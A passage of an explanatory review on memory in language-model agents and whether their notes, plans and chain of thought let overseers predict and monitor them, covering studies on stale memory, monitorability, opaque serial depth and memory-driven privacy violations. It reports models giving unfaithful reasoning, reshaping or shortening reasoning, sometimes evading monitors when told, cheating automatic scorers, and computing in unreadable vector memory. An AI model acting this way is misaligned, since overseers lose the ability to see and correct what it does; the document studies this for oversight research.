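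*Magnolia (2026)* shows more directly why notes help. The researchers replayed four tasks from a computational chemistry project with memory on and with memory off. In a third condition, they put the decisive facts in the prompt. The runs in this third condition passed every check that had separated the other two, so the runs without memory had failed because they lacked the project's own conventions, which chemical reasoning could not supply. However, the experiment covered only four tasks, and one run without memory did work out a numbering convention for itself.

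An earlier version of Magnolia's store contained an outdated setting. In runs with memory, the agent copied this setting until someone corrected the entry, and then the task passed in full.

### Notes that the agent holds but doesn't use

An agent can retrieve the right fact and still fail to act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes included the current value of a fact in 55 of the harder episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this.

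*ScrambleToolBench (2026)* is more informative about planning. It changes the identifiers that an agent needs for its tools partway through, and the agent's own record points to the next correct one. With memory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 139.9 actions in total instead of 154.9, and exactly repeated earlier calls 24.6 times instead of 38.2. But it tried the correct next identifier within three actions in only 12.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% for random choice, a difference small enough to be chance.

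Ritter and colleagues fixed the same problem in small agents by adding a planner. In ScrambleToolBench, letting the model reason for longer only made its search more efficient.

### When the facts change, or the notes do

An agent with outdated notes can do worse than one with no notes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested agents on streams of 160 tasks in which a hidden rule determined which tool worked. Partway through, the rule reversed, so the tool that had worked began to fail. They repeated the test with programs operating on real files, and ran another in which a user's preferences changed. The table gives success rates during the reversal.

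| Type of memory | Choice of tool | Real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Append-only (keeps every entry in use) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| Clears itself after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 | – |
| Revokes entries that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

Zhou and colleagues explain the append-only result with a simple inequality. Let $\xi$ be the chance that a search brings up the outdated entry, $\eta$ the chance that the agent follows it, and $b$ the benefit from other entries that are still true. The memory does worse than no memory when

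$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

If the agent retrieves the old entry 80% of the time and follows it in half of those cases, the rest of the memory has to add 40 percentage points to offset the loss.

The method that did best, TEPA, counts how many times later evidence has supported each entry, $s$, and contradicted it, $f$. It estimates the probability that the entry is still valid as $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, the formula for predicting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. TEPA revokes an entry if this estimate drops below 0.3. That rule alone would be very slow, because an entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures before it was revoked. So TEPA also revokes an entry when its recent success rate is low, which can happen after a handful of failures. It moves revoked entries to an archive, where an auditor can still read them.

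These runs used fixed programs in place of a language model, to separate the memory's effect from the model's randomness. The figures measure the rules for keeping memory, and a real model might notice that two entries conflict and prefer the newer one. Zhou and colleagues used a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a separate test of updated facts. Append-only memory scored 0.583, while TEPA and simply overwriting the old fact with the new one both scored 0.890. On questions that required joining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040.

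Repeatedly overwriting notes also makes them worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory and had the model distil the correct solutions into general lessons. When it did this in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle. When it rewrote the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The puzzles and solutions were the same in both cases, so the rewriting must have caused the drop.

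They then repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The no-memory figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had solved without memory. The drop between the first round and the tenth doesn't have this problem.

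Stronger models do better at this, but they still get worse over time. Zhang and colleagues gave a general coding agent full control of its notes over 400 steps, with different models behind it:

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so measuring the decline from it somewhat overstates the decline. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory.

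Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the models grouping together experiences that didn't share a structure, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied, and overfitting when the experiences were too similar. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as any of the methods for distilling them. When the agents could choose, they mostly kept raw records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to distil everything.

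Plans are especially easy to distort in this way. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation (2026)*, a woman talks about an academy she intends to build, and the model writes in its note that she is already building it. Replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised failures on questions that depended on the note by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. Removing the note altogether raised them only slightly more. The same kind of error in the hotel's progress notes would change "will test refunds" to "testing refunds", and the agent might treat the job as half done in its next session.

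It seems most practical to keep the raw record, mark entries that no longer hold, and let the model rewrite its lessons only occasionally. This also helps an overseer, who can then compare each lesson with the events behind it.

### A second model that keeps the notes

Agents also fail on long tasks when information is still in the context window but no longer affects what they do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this behavioural state decay. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status after a database lookup had shown an ordinary membership, and the agent paid compensation based on that claim.

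Wu and colleagues at Meta used a separate model to handle memory. Before each step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages and updates a bank of facts, attempts and outcomes. It then sends the working model either a short reminder or nothing. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39 of 85 tasks (45.9%) from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks such as debugging, up from 32 (37.6%) without it. When Opus 4.6 was the working model, adding the memory agent raised the total from 37 tasks to 39.

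An experiment on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, tested which part of the system was responsible for the results. Sonnet 4.5 performed the tasks in every condition.

| What the working model received | Passed, all 278 tasks | Passed, average of the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders from the notes when useful | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Reminders from the notes at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
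| Reminders from a model with no notes | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| All the notes at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the last column that combining notes with selective reminders works best. When every task counts equally, having a second model watch and comment adds 5.8 points, and the notes add another 0.4. With one attempt at each of 278 tasks, chance could easily move a score by three points. The experiment is decent evidence that having a stronger model watch and comment helps the agent, but weak evidence that the notes do.

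### Testing strategies on records of past runs

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, uses old records differently. Its agent makes hundreds of attempts to find better solutions to a technical problem, such as a faster program. Each attempt starts from scratch or continues from an earlier one, so the attempts form a tree. The system stores the files and score from each attempt. A short program called the exploration strategy decides which branches to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.

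After each live round, a language model writes several new versions of this program. The harness tests each version on the recorded trees. When a version chooses a branch, the harness looks up the result from the original run, so the test needs no new attempts. The version with the best average score, which balances solution quality against the number of attempts, directs the next live round.

This meets Bush and colleagues' three requirements for planning, and does so unusually openly. The strategies are the plans, the replay predicts their results, and the comparison decides which one runs. An overseer can read both the program and its scores. But the records only contain results for attempts that an agent has already made, so a version that would have searched somewhere new gets no credit for what it might have found. The winning version always scores at least as well as the old one on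 the records, though it may not do better live.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with the same agent using a fixed strategy. On two of four tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, the new strategies matched the fixed one's results, which had taken 1.79 and 2.43 times as many attempts. On the other two, the new strategies produced code that ran 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast after a similar number of attempts. On a statistical computing task, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 317 attempts with the new strategies and 550 with the fixed one. The program it wrote with the new strategies had a lower average running time but was slower on five of the six datasets. News reports repeated a figure of 162 times fewer attempts, which comes from a comparison with a different system that used a different model.

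They also tried condensing the history into written advice for the agent's prompt. On the one task where they tested this, the advice made the final result worse with either strategy.

### Training a model to take notes

In most of these experiments, the model was instructed to keep notes, but developers can also train it to do so with a reward. Du describes a system called Agentic Memory that learns by reinforcement when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. One habit that emerged was summarising before the context window filled up.

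These systems differ mainly in what they reward. Wu and colleagues describe three. Memory-as-Action trains the model's edits to its own working memory together with its performance on the task. Context-Folding adds rewards for splitting a job into subtasks and managing the context well. Mem-α gives the model a long history in pieces and rewards it for accurately answering questions about the whole history. The notes themselves are not graded, so a note increases the reward only if it helps the model answer a later question.

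A memory agent's reward is hard to learn from because the agent may write a hundred notes and get one score at the end. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent, they first had it imitate a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, but only on the turns that earlier runs had marked as likely to decide the outcome. The untrained model made the working agent slightly worse, lowering its average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. Imitation raised the reward to 0.720 and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.734, though the last step did not increase the number of tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench, the trained memory agent raised the working agent's score from 32 tasks to 35. By this account, much of what the model has to learn is when not to write a note.

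Training can't easily make up for a poor memory format. *AMBER (2026)* compares web agents with append-only memory to MemAgent, which rewrites its memory. When a website rejected an action, the rewritten memory still contained the rejection one step later in every case, two steps later in 25.6%, and five steps later in 0.8%. MemAgent repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, and AMBER 1.29 times. Append-only memory suits a single session on a website, where a rejection generally remains valid. Zhou and colleagues' reversals show what can happen over a longer period.

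None of these experiments yet shows learning to learn in Duan and colleagues' full sense, in which the reward covers a whole series of episodes. Wu and colleagues' memory agent is rewarded only for its current task, so it gets nothing for a note that would help only with a later one. Training an agent on a task stream like those in ReScopeBench, keeping its notes between tasks and adding up its scores, would be much closer to Duan and colleagues' method. Agents trained that way might start to explore on their own initiative.

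Language models learn a form of learning to learn from their original training on text, because predicting the next word of an unfamiliar document requires working out from the earlier part what kind of document it is. So a model can already make good use of notes it has never seen. But ordinary text gives it far less practice in maintaining notes for its own later use, which may be one reason the models in ReScopeBench recorded so few corrections.

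### Dividing the credit between model, notes and harness

An agent's ability to carry out a long plan could come from the model, the notes or the harness, and the experiments only partly separate these sources.

The notes are the easiest part to isolate, because a researcher can delete them and leave everything else unchanged, as in ReScopeBench and *Magnolia*. To isolate the model, a researcher can supply every fact it needs. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two AI judges agreed that the model had lost track of the current state in 16 of the 36, although human annotators tended to choose this explanation less often.

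Zheng and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.8 fixed and let their system rewrite the harness, the software around the model. Successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 129 to 144 out of 178 (0.7247 to 0.8090). Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, scored 0.75 with the same model. The system chose its best harness on the same 89 tasks used for the final score, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. The harness also controls how the agent stores and retrieves its notes, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of the rest of the harness.

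The effects of the model, its notes and the harness also don't simply add together. In ReScopeBench, keeping notes raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.4 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 49, so the benefit of notes depends on the model that reads them. To measure each part's contribution properly, a researcher would have to run every combination of model, notes and harness on the same tasks. An overseer who has tested the model with an empty memory in one harness has tested only one of those combinations.

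Nearly all of these scores also measure task completion. Notes can help an agent complete a task without helping it plan, by supplying a fact it would otherwise have to look up. ScrambleToolBench comes closest to testing whether an agent uses its own notes to decide what to do next, and the notes made no reliable difference in that test.

### Compared with the small trained agents

Language-model agents divide the work between weights and memory as the small networks do. Both kinds of agent look weaker when a tester clears the memory, and both can have a good map and fail to use it. They differ mostly because language-model agents store text. Someone who finds an error in the notes can correct it in a text editor, as happened with *Magnolia*, but nobody could do that with the vectors in Ritter and colleagues' agent. A different model can also use the notes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4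 write lessons that three smaller Qwen models then used. But the meaning of text can shift each time a model rewrites it, whereas Ritter and colleagues' agent never rewrote its entries. Text can contain instructions as well as observations, and a model may follow an instruction in its notes regardless of who wrote it.

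## Tests of whether the written plan is the plan the agent follows

An overseer can read a language-model agent's plan file at any time. How useful this is depends on whether the agent uses the file to choose its actions, or at least acts consistently with it, and an agent can do either without the other.

### Influence and predictability

Influence is how often the agent's behaviour changes when someone edits a note and leaves everything else alone. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently on a second run even with nothing edited. A fair measure subtracts those changes:

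$$\text{influence} = P(\text{action changes} \mid \text{note edited}) - P(\text{action changes} \mid \text{note left alone})$$

Predictability is how much better someone can forecast the action after reading the note:

$$\text{predictability} = P(\text{forecast right} \mid \text{note}) - P(\text{forecast right} \mid \text{no note})$$

The subtraction matters here too, since nobody needs a note to guess that an agent with a program to repair will edit the program.

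In an invented example, two agents handle refund requests for a hotel, and each approves half of them and refers the rest to a manager. Before each decision, the agent adds a line to its notes. Agent A writes "approve" or "refer", but decides from the guest's request without reading the line. Agent B writes the letter J or K and acts on it, but what each letter means depends on the day's earlier requests. Neither agent changes its decisions when rerun with the same notes.

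| Out of 100 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when someone swaps the line for the other one | 0 | 96 |
| Decisions that a reader of the line forecasts correctly | 97 | 52 |
| Decisions that a coin toss forecasts correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Influence | 0 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.47 | 0.02 |

An overseer can use Agent A's notes to spot a bad refund in advance, but deleting "approve" from them won't stop the refund. Editing Agent B's notes changes its decisions, but the overseer can't tell whether an edit will cause a refund or prevent one.

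Agent A's notes are also less trustworthy than one would expect from the 97. The line matches the decision because both come from the same reading of the request. If the guest sends another message after the agent has written the line, the agent may change its decision without the line changing.

### Deleting and rearranging plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested plans on agents that repair faults in real software. They analysed 21,120 runs by four models in the same harness. Its instructions normally include a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code and check the patch. The researchers deleted this plan, removed, added or reordered steps, or repeated the plan every five actions.

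Their compliance score is the cube root of three fractions multiplied together. One is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carried out, another is the share it began in the right order, and the last falls when the agent takes kinds of step that the plan doesn't include. One agent wrote its test before it had looked for the faulty code. It carried out all four steps, with three of them in order, so if it did nothing outside the plan it would score

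$$(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

That seems generous, because the patch didn't fix the fault.

A high score also doesn't show that the plan had any influence. The models Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the plan when it was deleted, though GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test. They had evidently learned the routine in training, so their agreement with the plan was partly like Agent A's agreement with its notes. When the plan put the patch before the test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first.

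DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less than the other models did, yet it solved far fewer problems when the plan was deleted. The plan clearly influenced it, but someone reading the plan would have predicted its steps poorly.

Changing the order of the steps seemed to raise DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 solved problems to 196, but after the researchers accounted for chance, the rates were 38.3% with the standard order and 38% with the new one. Repeating the plan during the run improved success for all four models, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as the context window fills. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a second set of problems that were harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training. An overseer who measured an agent's predictability on familiar tasks would therefore overestimate it on unfamiliar ones.

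People wrote these plans, and all four models are much weaker than the current leading ones. An agent's own plan would probably suit its habits better, which would raise compliance without showing that the plan influenced its actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) proposes a way to score agents on plans they declare themselves. The method divides the plan into units and counts a unit as complete only if there is evidence of it in the agent's actions or their results. It does not penalize valid revisions to the plan. That is sensible when judging the agent, but an overseer can predict less about the agent's next actions from a plan it can revise at any moment.

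### Blanking and swapping memories

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents built on 13 models in nine environments. Some of this experience was raw (full transcripts of earlier successes), and the rest was condensed into general lessons. The researchers emptied these records, shuffled the steps in the transcripts, swapped in irrelevant material and replaced lessons with strings of symbols.

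Changing the transcripts usually made the agents much less successful, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. One system stored only lessons, and deleting them lowered its success on all four kinds of web task. Replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly lowered it, and in some cases raised it slightly. The agents apparently benefited from having some text in that position, whatever it contained. An overseer who read those lessons would therefore learn little about how the agent would behave.

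Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, and in stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute this to vague lessons, a tendency to favour the immediate context over retrieved text, and tasks that the models can already do from general knowledge. However, they mostly measured success rates. An agent could take a different route after an edit to its lessons and succeed just as often, so the lessons may influence behaviour more than these results suggest.

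*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found much stronger effects for notes that an agent writes during the task. It used reinforcement learning to train models to keep notes in files. When the harness first cleared the context window, the researchers copied the run and continued it with the agent's notes intact, blank, or replaced by notes of similar length from another task, keeping everything else the same. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average across four environments, and another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. In a shopping environment, blank notes lowered it by 29.4 points.

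The studies probably differ because of what the notes contain. A progress note holds facts that the agent can't get from its weights, such as which items it has already checked, while many general lessons are advice it would have followed anyway. Training may also have taught these models to rely on their files. Either way, an overseer with limited time should read the progress notes first.

### What a model's reasoning reveals

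Most research on predictability concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text unfaithful when it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. These arguments are unlikely to be the real reason for both answers.

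Text that gives an unfaithful account of some of a model's steps can still show an overseer whether the model took a shortcut. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test in which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when a model had used one. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

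In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described chain-of-thought monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity. The co-authors came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI tests its models with a suite that Guan and colleagues published later that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in these tests one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did.

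| Type of test | Example | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The researchers add a hint to a question | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | A coding task that the model can pass by cheating the automatic scorer | Whether the model cheated |

In its basic form, the score is the rate at which the monitor catches the behaviour multiplied by the rate at which it correctly clears runs without it. A monitor that catches 80% of cases and clears 90% of the other runs scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. On this suite, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

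The intervention tests use both measures, because researchers first have to establish that the hint changed the answer and then ask whether the text reveals it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) builds this into its score:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of successful runs in which the monitor reports the hint's influence}}{\text{share of successful runs that the hint caused}},\ 1\right)$$

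Suppose a model passes 50% of the time without a hint and 80% with one. The hint caused 30 of every 80 successes, or 37.5%. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 30% of the successful runs, the score is 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8. This formula alone would give a perfect score to a monitor that flagged every run, so researchers have to count false alarms separately.

Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that such tests usually examine only the cases in which the model changed its answer, which discards much information. They also measure verbosity, because truthful reasoning can still leave out most of what mattered.

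### Why a long plan has to pass through text

The case for expecting the text to be useful rests on how language models compute. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early layer during the same pass, so the model has to write something down and read it on the next pass. If each step of a plan depends on the one before, a long enough plan will need more sequential steps than one pass allows, so part of it has to appear in the text.

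*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can perform without passing through something readable. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because the first four additions can happen at once, then two more, then the last.

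The figures are upper bounds, because there is no practical way to find the shallowest possible version of a calculation. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the smallest (1 billion weights) to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight version.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers in each internal vector and a context of $S$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

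$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and about a million tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Doubling the context adds 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. They define basic operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

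A model's depth limits how much it could compute outside its written reasoning, but doesn't show how much it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that shallow calculations probably can't solve the general problem of planning with uncertain outcomes, however many run in parallel. But particular plans can be much easier than the general case. The chess network in the tests of learned look-ahead processed positions up to seven moves ahead in a single pass. A harmful action that takes little planning, such as deleting a file, may leave no trace in the written reasoning.

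Text that the model needs can also be hard to interpret, as Agent B's letters were. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

### Memory kept as numbers

An agent that stores notes in plain text can run for days without increasing its opaque serial depth, because everything it carries from one call to the next is written in words. If it stores vectors instead, the calculation can continue from call to call without producing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network's size then no longer limits the depth. Sheffield and colleagues determine the depth by the longest chain of unreadable memories.

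If an agent makes 300 calls to the 5,100-deep model above and keeps text notes, its depth stays at 5,100. If each call instead reads a vector memory, works on it and writes the result back, the depth is about 300 × 5,100, or 1.53 million.

Hidden reasoning can build up in an agent's memory only when the agent computes new entries from old ones. Ritter and colleagues' navigating agent stored unreadable vectors, but each one encoded only what the agent had just seen and done, so hidden reasoning couldn't build up in its memory over hundreds of steps. Graves and colleagues' memory matrix allowed this buildup, because the controller could read a row, process it and write something new. An overseer who can't ban vector memory could still ask a developer to rule out this kind of processing.

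These estimates depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it over many rounds. If the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, the upper bound on the model's depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the comparable ordinary model. If they count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

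Sheffield and colleagues propose counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, nobody has added outputs without a human meaning, and nobody has trained the model to use the words as a code for some other kind of data. This rule lets a developer calculate the depth before spending money on training. It also counts garbled reasoning as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that the text will make sense. The researchers accept this because they wanted a measure of the architecture.

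### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had deployed widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is still text, so a switch to unreadable memory cannot explain the decline.

Part of the change is that Astra needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on competition maths problems without any written reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

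Even if the true increase is smaller, it shows the limits of depth as a measure. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. That is much less than the nearly ninefold rise in the maths result, so a model can apparently learn to do far more with each unit of depth.

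In the standard monitorability tests, Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote none or almost none. This caused most of the decline in monitorability. The gap between the models narrowed when both wrote at length, but it remained in a few tests. When researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of unfaithfulness, and longer reasoning doesn't remove it.

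Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors did better on Astra when they saw only its actions, but generally did worse when they saw everything, including its reasoning. These results are directly relevant to agents with memory, because an agent usually writes its notes by calling a tool, so the notes appear among its actions. But each test in the suite covers a single task, so the results don't show how well a monitor could predict an agent's behaviour from notes built up over weeks.

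OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought when a user asks it to, such as by writing in alternating capital and small letters. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A high rate is a concern for oversight because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out. This evidence is indirect, though. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the type of instruction and the test.

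OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

Nobody has established why monitorability fell. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that changes to training rewards or to the architecture could end readable reasoning. For example, if developers reward reasoning for looking harmless, a model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, so training can apparently change the text a great deal even when nobody grades it.

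OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the fall in monitorability. Both could be right, because controllability and monitorability are separate measurements.

OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests that told the model to hide something, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. The first point is only partly reassuring, because monitorability also fell in the standard tests, which contained no such instruction. On the second point, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The worry is reasonable, since a model whose reasoning reveals less would also give its testers fewer signs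 of bad intentions.

### Whether readable memory will last

The case for readable memory as an opportunity for oversight is stronger for long-running agents than for chatbots. A model that answers one question may not need to write anything first. On a three-day job, if the harness preserves only text between sessions, the agent has to write down whatever it needs to remember about the job, however much it can work out silently between notes. Agents succeeded less often when researchers blanked their notes, which shows that they do depend on them.

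Notes also have a practical advantage over the chain of thought, because the organisation running an agent can usually open its files but may not be able to see the model's reasoning. During the UK institute's tests of Astra, the interface available to users sometimes left out summaries of the reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

An agent's notes only need to contain what its next session would otherwise lack. Every session uses the same weights, so an aim that comes from the weights can reappear without being written down, much as the Sokoban network rebuilt its preferred plan after researchers replaced it. An overseer can expect the notes to include the state of the job, but should be less confident that they include the agent's motives.

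Readable memory is also easy to lose. Developers have a commercial reason to replace it with vectors, which can hold more than a short note and spare the model from turning its internal state into words and back. Ordinary testing might not reveal the loss, because the agent could become more capable at the same time. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models, alongside direct tests of monitorability. The published depth would reveal a switch to vector memory, but it would not have revealed most of what happened with Astra.

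OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor models through their internal activity, and training that makes models easier to monitor without teaching them to disguise their reasoning. It says it won't accept further declines in monitorability beyond a limit, which it does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

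## Experiments on how stored experience changes conduct after testing

Developers usually test an agent with an empty memory, or with the same prepared memory each time. Once the agent is deployed, its memory changes as it works, so it reaches unfamiliar situations just by doing its job. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this kind of testing, which is that an agent will behave well if its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current tool calls. That is sound for an agent that forgets everything between tasks, but testing an agent that keeps notes without those notes shows only how it behaves when first deployed.

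### How much of the agent a test covers

If the hotel's agent keeps 20 yes-or-no notes about the hotel and its guests, its memory can be in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 states. A thousand tests with an empty memory would cover only one of those states. If each test loaded a different state, they would still cover less than 0.1% of them.

Testing is less hopeless than these figures make it look, because most notes don't affect most decisions. If refund decisions depend on only three of the notes, only eight cases matter, and a thousand random memories would include each case about 125 times. Memories that differ slightly also tend to produce similar behaviour.

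What matters more is how many notes have to line up before the agent does something harmful. If $k$ notes each need a particular value, a random memory has all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, and the chance that at least one of $n$ tests includes such a memory is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-k})^n$$

| Notes that must line up | Share of memories that have them | Chance that 1,000 random tests include one |
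|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

So random testing is good at finding harm with a simple trigger but poor at finding harm with a complex one. The table assumes that every note is equally likely to be yes or no, but a real hotel's notes depend on its guests and staff, so many of the million states would never occur. A tester would do better to build memories by replaying realistic histories. Even that would miss false entries planted by outsiders, which Ding and colleagues warn can stay in memory and take effect much later.

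### The same test at different ages

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting an agent's violations as it works isn't enough to show the effect of its memory. The researchers gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dating from the period when it was approaching collapse. Violations such as leaking private information increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the messages themselves were becoming more sensitive.

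To remove this effect, Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it save anything. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved unsafely with its memory, behaved safely without it, and used unsafe content traceable to a stored item. They tested eight kinds of memory in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions.

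Violations rose as memory grew. The rate reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old records, and stayed at around 0.1 to 0.2 for an agent that kept only recent exchanges. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the test used only requests on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot. Violations also rose on a random set of requests, but at lower rates. Shuffling the history mostly preserved the rise, so the rise depends more on what the agent has stored than on the order in which it happened.

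The researchers also tested agents that work on a developer's computer and keep notes in plain text files. Each of 20 tasks came with a note the agent had written earlier, describing a routine that would expose passwords if followed carelessly. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on one platform (equivalent to two tasks in 20) and reached 0.30 on the other (six in 20).

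The sample was only twenty tasks, but the effect went in the same direction every time. The risky note was the same throughout, so an overseer who found it could not have judged the danger from the note alone. The danger also depended on how much harmless text surrounded the note.

### Constraints that go missing

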